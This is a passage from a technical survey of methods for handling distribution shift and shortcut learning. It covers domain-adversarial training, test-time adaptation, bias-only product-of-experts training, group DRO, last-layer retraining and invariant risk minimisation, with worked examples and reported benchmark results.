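In the best-known version, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), an encoder turns each input into a representation, a classifier predicts the label from the representation, and a discriminator predicts whether the representation came from a training or a target input. Training updates the encoder to lower the classifier's loss and raise the discriminator's loss. If training succeeds completely, the discriminator can do no better than chance. *Label Alignment Regularization for Distribution Shift* (2022) lists variants that have no discriminator and instead directly minimise a statistical distance between the two sets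 of representations, such as the difference between their covariance matrices.

Matching the distributions of training and target representations fails when the label frequencies differ. Suppose half of the training examples and 90% of the target examples are positive. If the representations have the same distribution in both, the classifier must predict "positive" at the same rate r on each. Its training error is at least |r − 0.5| and its target error at least |r − 0.9|, so the two errors add up to at least 0.4. A classifier that is perfect in training is then wrong on at least 40% of the target. To make the distributions match, the encoder has to place many target positives where the training negatives lie.

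Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved a general bound of this kind in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019), though it is looser and gives only about 0.07 for these numbers. They also trained DANN to transfer between three collections of handwritten and photographed digits with different label frequencies. Accuracy on the target rose quickly within the first ten iterations, then slowly declined while training accuracy kept rising. This fits the theory, but the collections also differ in appearance, so unequal label frequencies may not be the only cause.

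Equal label frequencies are not enough either. In a counterexample by Zhao and colleagues, training inputs lie between −1 and 0 and have label 1 in the right half of that interval. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2 and have label 1 in the left half. A rule that predicts 1 between −½ and 1½ is perfect on both. Suppose an encoder adds 1 to the training inputs and subtracts 1 from the target inputs. Both sets then fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so they are perfectly aligned, but their labels are opposite. Any rule's error rates on the two sets now add up to 100%. Alignment has reduced the divergence to zero but raised λ, the bound's remaining term, from 0 to 1, and this increase would go unnoticed without target labels.

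Alignment can also lead a model to rely on a shortcut. In the colour-and-shape example, the two colours are equally common in training and in every target, and so are the two shapes. A representation that keeps only colour or only shape is therefore perfectly aligned. Keeping both would break the alignment on the target with c = 0.1, because colour and shape conflict more often there than in training. Colour has a lower training error than shape, so an alignment method would keep only colour and score 10% on that target.

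### Test-time adaptation

In test-time adaptation, a model continues to change while people use it, so nobody has to collect target inputs beforehand. TENT, a widely used method, repeats the following steps:

1. A batch of target inputs arrives, and the model predicts class probabilities for each. Its normalisation layers rescale the internal activations using the mean and variance of this batch.
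2. The method computes the entropy of each prediction, −Σ p_c log p_c, where p_c is the probability of class c. With two classes, the entropy is 0.67 for probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.33 for 0.9 and 0.1.
3. One gradient step lowers the average entropy by adjusting only the scale and shift parameters of the normalisation layers.
4. The updated model processes the next batch.

Lower entropy means more confident predictions, and confident predictions are more often correct. But a model that puts every input in the same class with full confidence also has zero entropy. Minimising entropy can also reinforce a shortcut. Where colour and shape conflict, the best predictor for the training data gives the label indicated by colour a probability of 75%. Lowering the entropy pushes this probability towards 100%, although at c = 0.1 colour is right in only 4% of these cases.

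Other methods use two copies of the model. One copy, the teacher, assigns provisional labels to each batch of images, and the other, the student, learns to predict those labels from altered versions of the images. The teacher's parameters then move slightly towards the student's. The teacher therefore changes slowly, but the student is still trained on any labels the teacher gets wrong.

In the original setting for these methods, every batch is a random sample from one fixed target. *GoTTA be Diverse* (2026) distinguishes this setting from harder ones in which the target drifts, the classes arrive in uneven proportions, or both. For instance, a camera on a car may record only lorries for several minutes.

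Amar and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Controlling Temporal Pseudo-Label Marginals for Stable Online Test-Time Adaptation*, measured the effect of uneven class frequencies. They used ImageNet-C, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes with artificial noise, blur and similar damage, and drew about 84% of the images from 50 classes. With fast updates, a teacher–student method averaged 86.8% error, and in two of three runs its predictions collapsed into a few classes. Forcing the provisional labels to spread evenly over all classes prevented the collapse and cut the error to 48.1%. Using the true class frequencies cut it further, to 46.1%.

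Spreading predictions evenly across classes assumes that the target's classes are equally common, which can be wrong. When only the same 50 classes appeared throughout, EATA, a cautiously tuned method, had 44.2% error on its fifth pass through the images. Spreading predictions evenly raised the error to 48.7%, while using the true class frequencies lowered it to 42.6%.

Methods designed for uneven streams do not always handle them well. *ADVMEM* (2025) reports that one such method, RoTTA, lost 28% of its performance when objects in video arrived in bursts. By contrast, *Adapting in the Dark* (2026) reports that its method, BETA, reached 61.8% accuracy on an uneven stream and 62.6% on a random one. This result is encouraging, but the method's developers ran the test themselves and used artificially damaged images.

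### Choosing the settings without target labels

Test-time adaptation is sensitive to its learning rate, which sets the size of each update. When Amar and Lindenbaum raised TENT's learning rate on an ordinary, balanced stream, its error rose from 67.5% to 95.9%. Developers normally choose such settings using labelled validation data, but here the target data has no labels.

*Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (Cygert, Sójka and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways of choosing. The table gives TENT's accuracy on three targets: two sets of damaged images, and DomainNet-126, which shows the same kinds of objects in different visual styles.

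| How the settings were chosen | CIFAR100-C | ImageNet-C | DomainNet-126 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 53.6% | 18.0% | 54.7% |
| Lowest entropy on the target | 5.3% | 1.5% | 8.2% |
| Highest accuracy on training-distribution data | 59.9% | 28.0% | 49.9% |
| Accuracy on 100 labelled target images | 59.2% | 30.3% | 52.0% |
| Accuracy on all target labels (oracle selection) | 60.2% | 31.4% | 52.2% |

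Choosing settings by entropy works very badly because it selects those under which the model collapses. Choosing them with a hundred target labels comes close to oracle selection, but then the method is no longer label-free. On DomainNet-126, TENT is worse than no adaptation even with the best settings, and someone without target labels could not reliably detect this. Settings can also fail on a longer stream. When Cygert and colleagues repeated the CIFAR100-C images ten times, settings tuned on another dataset gave 28.7% accuracy, compared with 60.4% for oracle selection.

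Later work has not settled on a better way to tune these methods. *When Test-Time Adaptation Meets Self-Supervised Models* (2025) picked the learning rate with the lowest mean error for each method and dataset, a choice that requires labels. For TENT on ImageNet-C, the chosen rate differed by a factor of 1,000 between two pretrained models. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tuned on ImageNet-C and used the same settings on other datasets, but one established method, CoTTA, did better with its default learning rate. In medical image segmentation, *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) found that substitutes for labels, such as entropy, vary too much between medical centres to give stable results.

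For language models, some developers supply the missing knowledge beforehand. *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs* (2026) trains a separate network on questions with known answers to set each layer's learning rate, then uses that network on questions without answers. Shen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation*, adapt a model while it writes a story. After each passage, a scoring function rates the text for social bias. If the score exceeds a threshold, the model takes a few training steps on a small collection of safe text. The scoring function, threshold and safe text are fixed in advance, so a kind of bias the scoring function does not recognise never triggers an update.

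## Training against a bias named in advance

A developer may know which shortcut will fail on the target distribution even without data from it. In August and September 2019, three groups published methods that use this knowledge to build a bias-only model, then use that model to correct the main one.

### Building a bias-only model

A bias-only model is an ordinary classifier with a restricted input. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, built one for the word-overlap shortcut in MNLI. They computed five features for each pair of sentences:

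- whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise
- whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise
- the percentage of hypothesis words that do
- the average distance in meaning between a word in one sentence and its nearest counterpart in the other, measured with word vectors
- the largest of these distances

They then trained a linear classifier on these features to separate entailment from neutral and contradiction. When every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, as in the HANS pairs, a classifier that uses only these features will favour entailment.

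Another bias-only model for the same task takes the whole hypothesis as input but not the premise. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses often contradicted the premise by negating it, so words like "not" predict the contradiction label. In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, He, Zha and Wang (2019) fine-tuned BERT on hypotheses alone. The model reached 52.5% accuracy on MNLI and 61.8% on SNLI, an earlier dataset based on image captions. Always choosing the most common label would give about 35%.

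Judging whether one sentence entails another requires reading both, so a score this far above 35% indicates a shortcut. But the words of the hypothesis also carry meaning that the task requires, so He et al. leave the input as it is and change the loss.

### Three ways to correct the main model

In the basic version, the developer trains the bias-only model first and freezes it. For each training example, the developer then combines the two models' predictions into one loss and updates only the main model's parameters to lower it. After training, the developer discards the bias-only model. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, train both models at once, but stop the bias-only model's loss from changing any parameters the two models share.

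Let b_k and m_k be the probabilities that the bias-only model and the main model give to label k, and let y be the correct label. **Product of experts** multiplies them and rescales the results to add up to 1:

p̂_k = b_k m_k / Σ_j b_j m_j, with loss −log p̂_y.

The gradient of this loss with respect to the main model's score for the correct label is −(1 − p̂_y). If the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability close to 1, p̂_y is also close to 1 and the example barely changes the main model. If the bias-only model gives every label the same probability, p̂ equals m and the update is the same as in standard training.

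The product is the right combination if the shortcut and the rest of the input are independent given the label and all labels are equally common. Clark and colleagues considered independence too strong an assumption and proposed the **learned-mixin**, which lets the main model decide how far to trust the bias-only model on each input:

p̂_k ∝ m_k · b_k^g(x), where g(x) = log(1 + exp(w · h(x))).

Here h(x) is the main model's last hidden layer and w is a vector learned in training. With g = 1 this is product of experts, and with g = 0 it is standard training. On an example that the bias-only model gets right, a larger g makes the gradient smaller. Since training can remove the correction by driving g to 0, Clark and colleagues also tested a version with a penalty on the entropy of the bias-only part, which favours large values of g.

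**Debiased focal loss**, from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, uses the bias-only model only to weight the ordinary loss:

−(1 − b_y)^γ log m_y.

The gradient is the standard training gradient multiplied by (1 − b_y)^γ, which is close to 0 when the bias-only model is confident and right. The default γ is 2. Setting γ = 1 gives a simple reweighting method that Clark and colleagues used as a baseline.

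The table gives the size of the gradient on the correct label's score when there are two labels, the main model still gives each a probability of 0.5, and the bias-only model gives one of them a probability of 0.9.

| Method | Bias-only model right | Bias-only model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Product of experts | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Learned-mixin with g = 2 | 0.012 | 0.988 |
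| Debiased focal loss with γ = 2 | 0.005 | 0.405 |

Reweighting uses only the probability that the bias-only model assigns to the correct label, so it can miss a shortcut. In one test, Clark and colleagues added to each MNLI hypothesis a token that matched the correct label only 3% of the time, so the token nearly always ruled out one of the three labels. The bias-only model then assigned the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, which made the weights nearly uniform. On test data with random tokens, reweighting scored 70.4%, compared with 68.1% for standard training and 77.3% for product of experts.

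No version of this training can help if the shortcut works on every training example. A perfect bias-only model then reduces the main model's gradient to zero, as He and colleagues point out, so the developer needs other data.

### Product of experts on colour and shape

The combined prediction p̂ has the lowest expected loss when it equals the true training probabilities P(k | x), which requires the main model to satisfy m_k ∝ P(k | x)/b_k. This population optimum assumes unlimited training data and a main model flexible enough to represent any function of colour and shape.

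In training, colour indicates the correct label 90% of the time, or odds of 9 to 1, and shape does so 75% of the time, or odds of 3 to 1. Together, they give odds of 27 to 1 for their shared label when they agree, and 3 to 1 for colour's label when they conflict. A calibrated bias-only model of colour always gives colour's label odds of 9 to 1. Dividing the combined odds by 9 leaves 3 to 1 for colour's label when shape agrees and 3 to 1 against it when shape disagrees. The main model therefore gives shape's label a probability of 75% in both cases and ignores colour.

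A bias-only model with a different confidence in colour leaves a different main model:

| Bias-only model's confidence in colour | Main model's probability for colour's label (shape agrees / disagrees) | Resulting rule | Accuracy at c = 0.9 | Accuracy at c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (it models an uninformative feature) | 0.96 / 0.75 | colour | 90% | 10% |
| 0.7 (underconfident) | 0.92 / 0.56 | colour | 90% | 10% |
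| 0.9 (calibrated) | 0.75 / 0.25 | shape | 75% | 75% |
| 0.98 (overconfident) | 0.36 / 0.06 | reversed colour | 10% | 90% |

The main model's rule changes when the bias-only model's confidence passes 0.75, and again at 27/28 (about 0.964). Above 27/28, the bias-only model is more confident in the label colour predicts than colour and shape together justify. The main model then has to favour the opposite label on every input for the product of the two models to match the true probabilities. A benchmark that reverses the colour shortcut would rank this main model above the one that uses shape.

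In the first row, the developer named the wrong feature. Suppose the bias-only model sees only the size of the shapes, and size is unrelated to the label. The bias-only model then gives each label a probability of 50%, so the division changes nothing and the main model learns the colour rule exactly as in standard training.

A bias-only model can also capture too much. If its inputs include both colour and shape, it accounts for everything predictable about the label, and the main model does no better than chance. He et al. came close to this with a bias-only model that used all the words of both sentences but ignored their order. It scored 81.2% on SNLI. Training against it lowered accuracy on ordinary SNLI test data from 85.3% to 62.6% for a main model that also ignores word order, and from 90.8% to 84.7% for BERT, which can use word order.

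The other two methods can also make the model learn the reversed colour rule. Debiased focal loss with a calibrated bias-only model gives examples where colour is wrong 9^γ times the weight of examples where it is right. At γ = 1 this exactly offsets colour's 9 to 1 odds of being right, so the optimum is the shape rule. Once γ exceeds 1.5, the factor exceeds 27 and the optimum is the reversed colour rule, so the default of γ = 2 is too strong for this example. Real bias-only models are often less confident than 0.9, which weakens the effect of a given γ.

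The learned-mixin has no unique optimum. A main model that uses colour with g = 0 achieves the same training loss as one that uses only shape with g = 1. The entropy penalty favours ever larger g, which passes the point of reversal at g = 1.5. The strength of the correction therefore depends on the size of the penalty and on how far training proceeds.

Clark and colleagues observed a similar overcorrection in product of experts. They put a token before each hypothesis. In four fifths of the examples, the token matched the label 90% of the time, and in the rest it was random. A second token, which the bias-only model did not see, marked the random cases. The bias-only model was overconfident in those cases, and the main model compensated by giving the label indicated by the first token an average probability of 22.5%, when a model that ignored the token would have given it 33%. The learned-mixin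 set g to almost 0 in those cases and to about 1.9 elsewhere, and gave the indicated label an average probability of 34.5% in the random cases. On test data with random tokens, the learned-mixin scored 75.8%, compared with 71.9% for product of experts and 78.9% for a model trained on random tokens from the start.

### Calibrating the bias-only model

Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021) proved in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* that once a bias-only model's calibration error exceeds a threshold, the main model agrees less often with the core features as the error grows. The threshold is lower when the core features leave more doubt about the label. In the colour-and-shape example, the main model learns the shape rule if the bias-only model's confidence is between 0.75 and 0.964. If shape were right only 60% of the time, that range would narrow to 0.857–0.931.

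A second theorem concerns in-distribution accuracy with two labels. The main model departs from the best prediction for the training distribution exactly when the bias-only model gives that prediction a higher probability than its true probability given the full input. In the colour and shape example, that true probability is 27/28 when the features agree and 3/4 when they conflict, which gives the two thresholds above.

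To test the theory, Xiong and colleagues calibrated the bias-only model before training the main model, BERT. They tried two methods. Temperature scaling divides all the bias-only model's scores by one fitted number, which changes its confidence but never its preferred label. Dirichlet calibration fits a linear transformation of the log probabilities and can also change the preferred label.

They used two shortcuts. The first was word overlap in MNLI, with HANS as the test. The second was in FEVER, a dataset in which a model decides whether evidence from Wikipedia supports a claim, and the wording of the claim often reveals the label. A test set called FEVER-Symmetric removes this clue by pairing each claim with evidence for different labels. The table gives the main model's accuracy with product of experts, averaged over five runs.

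| Shortcut and calibration | Calibration error of bias-only model | Accuracy of bias-only model | Accuracy of main model on special test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, none | 9.83 | 54.8% | 68.1% |
| Word overlap, temperature scaling | 7.70 | 54.8% | 69.1% |
| Word overlap, Dirichlet | 4.47 | 69.9% | 70.7% |
| Claim wording, none | 7.11 | 60.6% | 62.0% |
| Claim wording, temperature scaling | 6.23 | 60.6% | 63.3% |
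| Claim wording, Dirichlet | 1.73 | 62.7% | 65.9% |

Standard training scored 61.2% on HANS and 56.5% on FEVER-Symmetric. The order of the results fits the theory, but Dirichlet calibration also made the word-overlap model 15 points more accurate, so some of its gain may come from a better model of the shortcut. Temperature scaling isolates the effect of confidence, but it gained only one point on HANS, with standard deviations of about three points between runs.

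The word-overlap model was overconfident, and calibrating it with the Dirichlet method raised the main model's in-distribution accuracy on MNLI from 82.8% to 84.1%. A hypothesis-only model was underconfident, and calibrating it lowered that accuracy from 83.2% to 82.7%. The second theorem predicts both changes.

Calibration did not always help. On HANS, it lowered the learned-mixin's accuracy from 65.5% to 62.7%, though the theory does not cover that method because g can undo the calibration. Results on image classification were inconsistent. Xiong and colleagues suggest that image labels are less open to dispute, so calibration error would have to be larger to do harm.

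### Where the target knowledge enters

Developers can calibrate using only training data, but they need knowledge of the target distribution to choose the feature. The most direct method Clark and colleagues suggest is to pick features that predict the label in the training data but that the developer knows are unrelated, or inversely related, to the label in the test data.

On the usual benchmarks, developers have that knowledge because the test sets were designed to break a specific shortcut. McCoy and colleagues built HANS around word overlap, and the bias-only models for HANS measure word overlap. VQA-CP, a dataset of questions about images, is split so that the typical answer to each type of question differs between training and test. "Tennis" is the most common answer to "What sport" questions in the training set, and "skiing" in the test set. Clark and colleagues used a bias-only model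 that receives only the question type. With it, the learned-mixin with entropy penalty raised accuracy from 39.2% to 52.1%, although Clark and colleagues chose the size of the penalty on the test set.

One of their experiments shows how much it can help to know more precisely how the target test was written. Adversarial SQuAD is a reading test in which each passage contains an extra sentence that resembles the question but does not answer it. The first bias-only model picked the sentence that shared the most distinctive words with the question. The second did the same but ignored pronouns and numbers, because the extra sentences never repeat those from the question. The learned-mixin with entropy penalty raised the F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, from 42.5 to 48.3 with the first model and to 51.8 with the second.

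Naming the right bias may not be enough if the target differs in other ways. He et al. built a bias-only model with features for both word overlap and negation, which helped BERT a great deal on HANS. They then used two stress tests that alter the same features by appending phrases such as "false is not true" to the sentences. The method raised BERT's F1 score on entailed pairs only from 2.4 to 4.3 in the negation test, and lowered it from 19.2 to 15.0 in the overlap test. The appended phrases change the relation between shortcut and label, but they are also unfamiliar text, which the method does not address.

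### Unnamed biases and several biases at once

If a method made models reason better in general, training against one shortcut should also help with others. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues tested this with BERT on MNLI. They used HANS to test for the word-overlap shortcut, and a "hard" set of examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong to test for shortcuts in the hypothesis.

| Bias named in training (product of experts) | Hard set | HANS |
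|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 77.6% | 61.9% |
| Hypothesis wording | 79.2% | 60.4% |
| Word overlap | 77.9% | 66.3% |
| Both | 78.6% | 68.0% |

Training against one bias gave little or no benefit on the test for the other. The hard set is also a lenient test, because it contains only examples on which the shortcut fails. In the colour-and-shape example, such a set has c = 0, so the reversed colour rule would score 100% on it.

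He and colleagues found more transfer. Training BERT against a hypothesis-only model raised its F1 score on the non-entailed pairs of the basic word-overlap part of HANS from 7.8 to 79.8. Training against overlap features gave a lower score of 70.9 on those pairs but better results on the other two parts of HANS. Two weaker main models gained far less from training against the hypothesis-only model. The two papers trained BERT differently, and He and colleagues trained the corrected model for twice as many passes through the data as the standard one. Results on HANS also vary so much from run to run that the reliability of such transfer remains unclear from either comparison.

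To handle several named biases, Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues multiply the main model's probabilities by those of every bias-only model. This assumes the biases are independent given the label. If two calibrated bias-only models both detect colour, their product has odds of 81 to 1, well above the 27 to 1 at which the main model starts predicting against colour. Their joint version of debiased focal loss avoids this double counting by averaging the bias-only predictions instead. It scored 78.4% on the hard set and 69.1% on HANS.

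Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also trained BERT on SNLI against a hypothesis-only model and tested it on 12 other datasets. Product of experts beat standard training on ten of them, by 0.2 to 3.8 points, and did slightly worse on the two MNLI test sets, whose biases closely resemble SNLI's. These gains are the best evidence that the method is useful more broadly, but they required labelled target data. The datasets contain different amounts of the bias, so the researchers adjusted the strength of the correction for each one on its own validation set.

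### Use with language models in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still train language models against named biases, though the recent examples are too few to show how common this is. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, Mathew (2026) trained a 14-million-parameter model on SNLI. The debiasing method barely changed the model's accuracy (89.3% to 89.1%) but reduced its agreement with a hypothesis-only model from 49.9% to 45.0%. This is weak evidence for product of experts, because the method used instead weights examples by the hypothesis-only model's confidence, whether or not its prediction is right. The paper also reports two different accuracies for the hypothesis-only model, 57.7% and 45.8%.

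For models that take both text and images, *Beyond Spurious Signals* (2025) trains separate components against text bias and image bias and learns which to use for each input. The developers still name the two sources of bias in advance, but the components learn from altered examples instead of having their predictions multiplied by those of a bias-only model during training.

Similar corrections now appear in the reward models that score language models' answers. In *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, Weon and Kang (2026) predict a score from surface features such as length and subtract the predicted part, without retraining the model. They tested a reward model on pairs of programs, one correct and one faulty. It scored the correct program higher in 50.7% of cases when only the faulty one had comments, and in 61.5% when only the correct one did. The subtraction reduced this gap from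 10.8 points to 3.7. On existing language datasets, it sometimes improved agreement with human labels on the examples that a surface-only predictor got wrong, but in every setting where it did, agreement over the whole dataset fell.

Correcting one named bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a language model by reinforcement learning with a penalty on long answers. The answers became shorter, but the model became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. The paper also proves that a successful correction, an overcorrection and a shift to another bias can all produce the same scores on the data used to check the reward model, even if the checker knows the true reward of every answer. To tell them apart, a developer has to examine the answers the language model gives after training on the corrected reward.

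## Group labels and training environments

To build a bias-only model, a developer has to turn the shortcut into a feature that a classifier can use. Developers can also specify what may change by labeling the training examples. Group labels record the shortcut's value for each example. Environment labels record only which environment each example came from, so the method has to infer which features change between environments.

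### Minimising the largest group loss

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average training loss with the loss of whichever group fares worst. It looks for the model parameters θ that minimise

max_g (1/n_g) Σ_{i in g} ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where n_g is the number of training examples in group g.

In the colour-and-shape example, the colour rule scores 100% on the two groups where colour predicts the correct label and 0% on the other two. The shape rule scores 75% on all four. The colour rule therefore has the higher average training accuracy, 90% to 75%, but the shape rule has the higher worst-group accuracy, 75% to 0%.

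Sagawa and colleagues keep a weight q_g for each group, with the weights adding up to 1, and repeat these steps:

1. Draw a group at random and an example from it, and compute the model's loss ℓ on the example.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η_q ℓ), where η_q is a step size, and rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
3. Update the model by an ordinary gradient step multiplied by q_g.

With η_q = 0.1, a loss of 2 raises a group's weight by 22% before rescaling, and a loss of 0.1 raises it by 1%. Groups with high losses therefore gain influence until the model improves on them. An earlier algorithm picked the group with the worst average loss at each step, which made training less stable. Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, the gap to the best possible worst-group loss shrinks as 1/√T after T steps, but this guarantee does not extend to neural networks.

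### Why group DRO needs strong regularisation

Once a large network fits every training example, every group's loss is close to zero, so group DRO has nothing left to correct. With ordinary settings, its worst-group test accuracy was the same as that of standard training on CelebA and only 0.7 points higher on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds, however, it was 16.9 points higher.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore prevented the networks from fitting all the training data. On Waterbirds they raised the L2 penalty to 10,000 times its usual strength. A network under such a penalty can't fit every training example, and the training objective determines which ones it misclassifies. Networks given standard training misclassified many of the rare examples, and their worst-group accuracy was 35.7% on the training data and 21.3% on the test data. Group DRO reached 97.5% and 84.6%. On CelebA, with a penalty 1,000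 times the usual strength, worst-group test accuracy was 37.8% for standard training and 86.7% for group DRO.

Stopping after three passes through the data instead of 20 helped BERT on MultiNLI, but a stronger penalty did not. With this early stopping, group DRO scored 77.7% on the worst group, compared with 66.0% for standard training.

Even with the penalty, accuracy on the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n_g to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 examples and 0.03 for one of 3,498, so training gives the small group more weight. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA.

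### Balancing the groups

A simpler use of group labels is to discard examples until every group is the size of the smallest. Suppose the colour-and-shape training set has 10,000 examples. Colour predicts the label correctly in two groups of 4,500 and incorrectly in two groups of 500. Keeping 500 examples from each group leaves 2,000, and colour is right for half of them, which is no better than chance. Standard training on this subset therefore learns the shape rule.

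Group subsampling discards most of the training data, keeping 224 of 4,795 images in Waterbirds and 5,548 of 162,770 in CelebA. Drawing from each group equally often keeps all the data, but a large network can eventually fit the rare examples individually, as it does under importance weighting. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, demonstrated this with a linear classifier that received one core feature, one shortcut and 1,200 noise features. When they drew equally from each group, the classifier did well only if they stopped training at the right time, because it later memorised the rare examples by their noise. When they used subsampling, it relied on the core feature.

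Last-layer retraining uses the full training set for most of the network and a balanced set only for the end. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proceed as follows:

1. Train a network on all the training data in the standard way, without group labels.
2. Discard its last layer and compute the representation of each example in a held-out set with group labels.
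3. Subsample this set to equal group sizes and fit a logistic regression from representation to label, with an L1 penalty that sets the weights of many features to zero.
4. Repeat the third step ten times with different random subsets, and use the average of the fitted weights as the new last layer.

The penalty matters because the balanced Waterbirds set has only about 500 examples, while the representation has 2,048 features. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 87.7% instead of 92.9%. The penalty's strength is the only setting to tune in the retraining step.

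The table gives worst-group test accuracy from three sets of experiments.

| Experiments | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | Standard training | 63.7% | 47.8% |
| | Equal sampling from each group | 88.0% | 83.3% |
| | Group DRO | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | Standard training | 85.5% | 79.7% |
| | Group subsampling | 89.1% | 85.6% |
| | Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% |
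| Kirichenko and colleagues | Standard training | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| | Last-layer retraining | 92.9% | 88.3% |

Methods can be compared reliably only within one set of experiments, because the results of standard training alone vary between experiments by 22 points on Waterbirds and 33 on CelebA. Much of that variation probably comes from tuning. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for every method, including standard training, and chose among them by worst-group accuracy on validation data. The benefit of group DRO over standard training then fell to 1.6 points on Waterbirds and 7.2 on CelebA. Group DRO and subsampling did not differ significantly on either dataset, and subsampling was about seven times faster to train.

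On MultiNLI, by contrast, group DRO reached 78.0%, while subsampling and equal sampling both stayed below 70%. Discarding data cannot fully explain the gap, since equal sampling discards none. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that one factor is that negation words help with only a small proportion of the examples. Last-layer retraining scored 74.7% on MultiNLI, but nobody in these papers ran it alongside group DRO. The group DRO figures that Kirichenko and colleagues print next to their own are identical to those of Sagawa and colleagues.

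Fitting the last layer to held-out data also matters. When Kirichenko and colleagues used a balanced part of the training set instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA. A likely reason is that the network has already memorised its rare training examples, so their representations differ from those of new examples. A further CelebA result supports this explanation: accuracy rose to 89.0% when the rare groups were left out of the network's initial training and used only to fit the last layer.

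### When the groups are wrong or incomplete

All these methods assume that the target is a mixture of the labelled groups, q(x, y) = Σ_g q_g P_g(x, y), where P_g is the distribution within group g and only the proportions q_g may change. In the colour-and-shape example, these mixtures cover every c from 0 to 1, including targets where colour is nearly always wrong, because some training examples already have the wrong colour. They do not cover a target where shape becomes less reliable.

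The assumption also fails if the developer labels the wrong feature. Suppose the groups are based on the size of the shapes, which is unrelated to both colour and label. The colour rule is then right 90% of the time in every group. Its worst-group accuracy is 90%, compared with 75% for the shape rule, so group DRO chooses the colour rule. Balancing the groups does not help, because colour remains as reliable as before.

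Group labels can improve robustness even when they are only related to the shortcut. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person wears lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes such as glasses. Combined with the two hair colours, these five attributes made 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups of gender and hair colour was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when they used gender and 37.8% for standard training.

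A missing group is harder to deal with. Suppose red inputs are usually labeled A and green inputs B, and the training set has no green As. A rule that predicts B for every green input and uses shape for red ones scores 100% on green Bs and 75% on red As and red Bs. Its worst-group training accuracy is 75%, the same as that of a rule that uses only shape, so Group DRO's objective doesn't favor the shape-only rule. The first rule also has higher average accuracy on the training data, but it scores 0% on green As, where the shape-only rule scores 75%.

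Last-layer retraining needs examples of a rare group only in the small balanced set used to retrain the layer. Kirichenko and colleagues removed all the rare groups from the data used to train the network, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 31.9%. Retraining the last layer on a balanced set that included those groups raised it to 89.9%. The developer still has to know which group is missing and find labelled examples of it. The Waterbirds results also depend on pretraining the network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Without pretraining, last-layer retraining on held-out data reached only 53.9%.

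### Invariance across environments

Environment labels are often easier to get than group labels. For example, medical slides come with the name of the hospital. But using environments as the groups in group DRO protects only against new mixtures of those environments. If colour predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in the other, this protection is not enough to stop a model from relying on colour.

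Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, uses differences between environments to infer which features are shortcuts. It looks for a representation on which the same last layer is optimal in every environment. If the representation keeps only colour, the best last layer gives the label indicated by colour a probability of 90% in the first environment and 80% in the second, so no single last layer is optimal in both. If the representation keeps only shape, the best probability is 75% in both environments, so one last layer is enough and IRM selects shape over colour.

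If colour predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in both environments, their data have the same distribution. For any representation, the same classifier is then optimal in both, so every representation passes IRM's invariance test. IRM then chooses the model with the lowest loss, which relies on colour. The environments help only if the shortcut's reliability differs between them, and someone has to collect or divide the data so that it does.

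Checking whether a last layer is optimal would require a separate optimisation for every candidate representation. In practice, Arjovsky and colleagues minimise

Σ_e [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ (d/dw Rᵉ(w·Φ) at w = 1)² ].

Here Φ is the whole model, which outputs a score for each input, and Rᵉ(Φ) is its average loss in environment e. The number w multiplies every score and stays fixed at 1. The derivative with respect to w measures whether the loss in environment e would fall if all predictions became more confident or less confident. It is zero when neither change would help. λ sets the weight of the squared derivatives relative to the ordinary loss.

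A model that always gives the label indicated by colour a probability of 85% is a compromise between the two environments. Its score is log(0.85/0.15), or 1.73, and with cross-entropy loss the derivative is 1.73 × (0.85 − c), where c is how often colour is right. The derivative is −0.087 in the first environment, where the model is underconfident, and 0.087 in the second, where it is overconfident. The squared derivatives add up to 0.015. For the shape model, both derivatives are zero.

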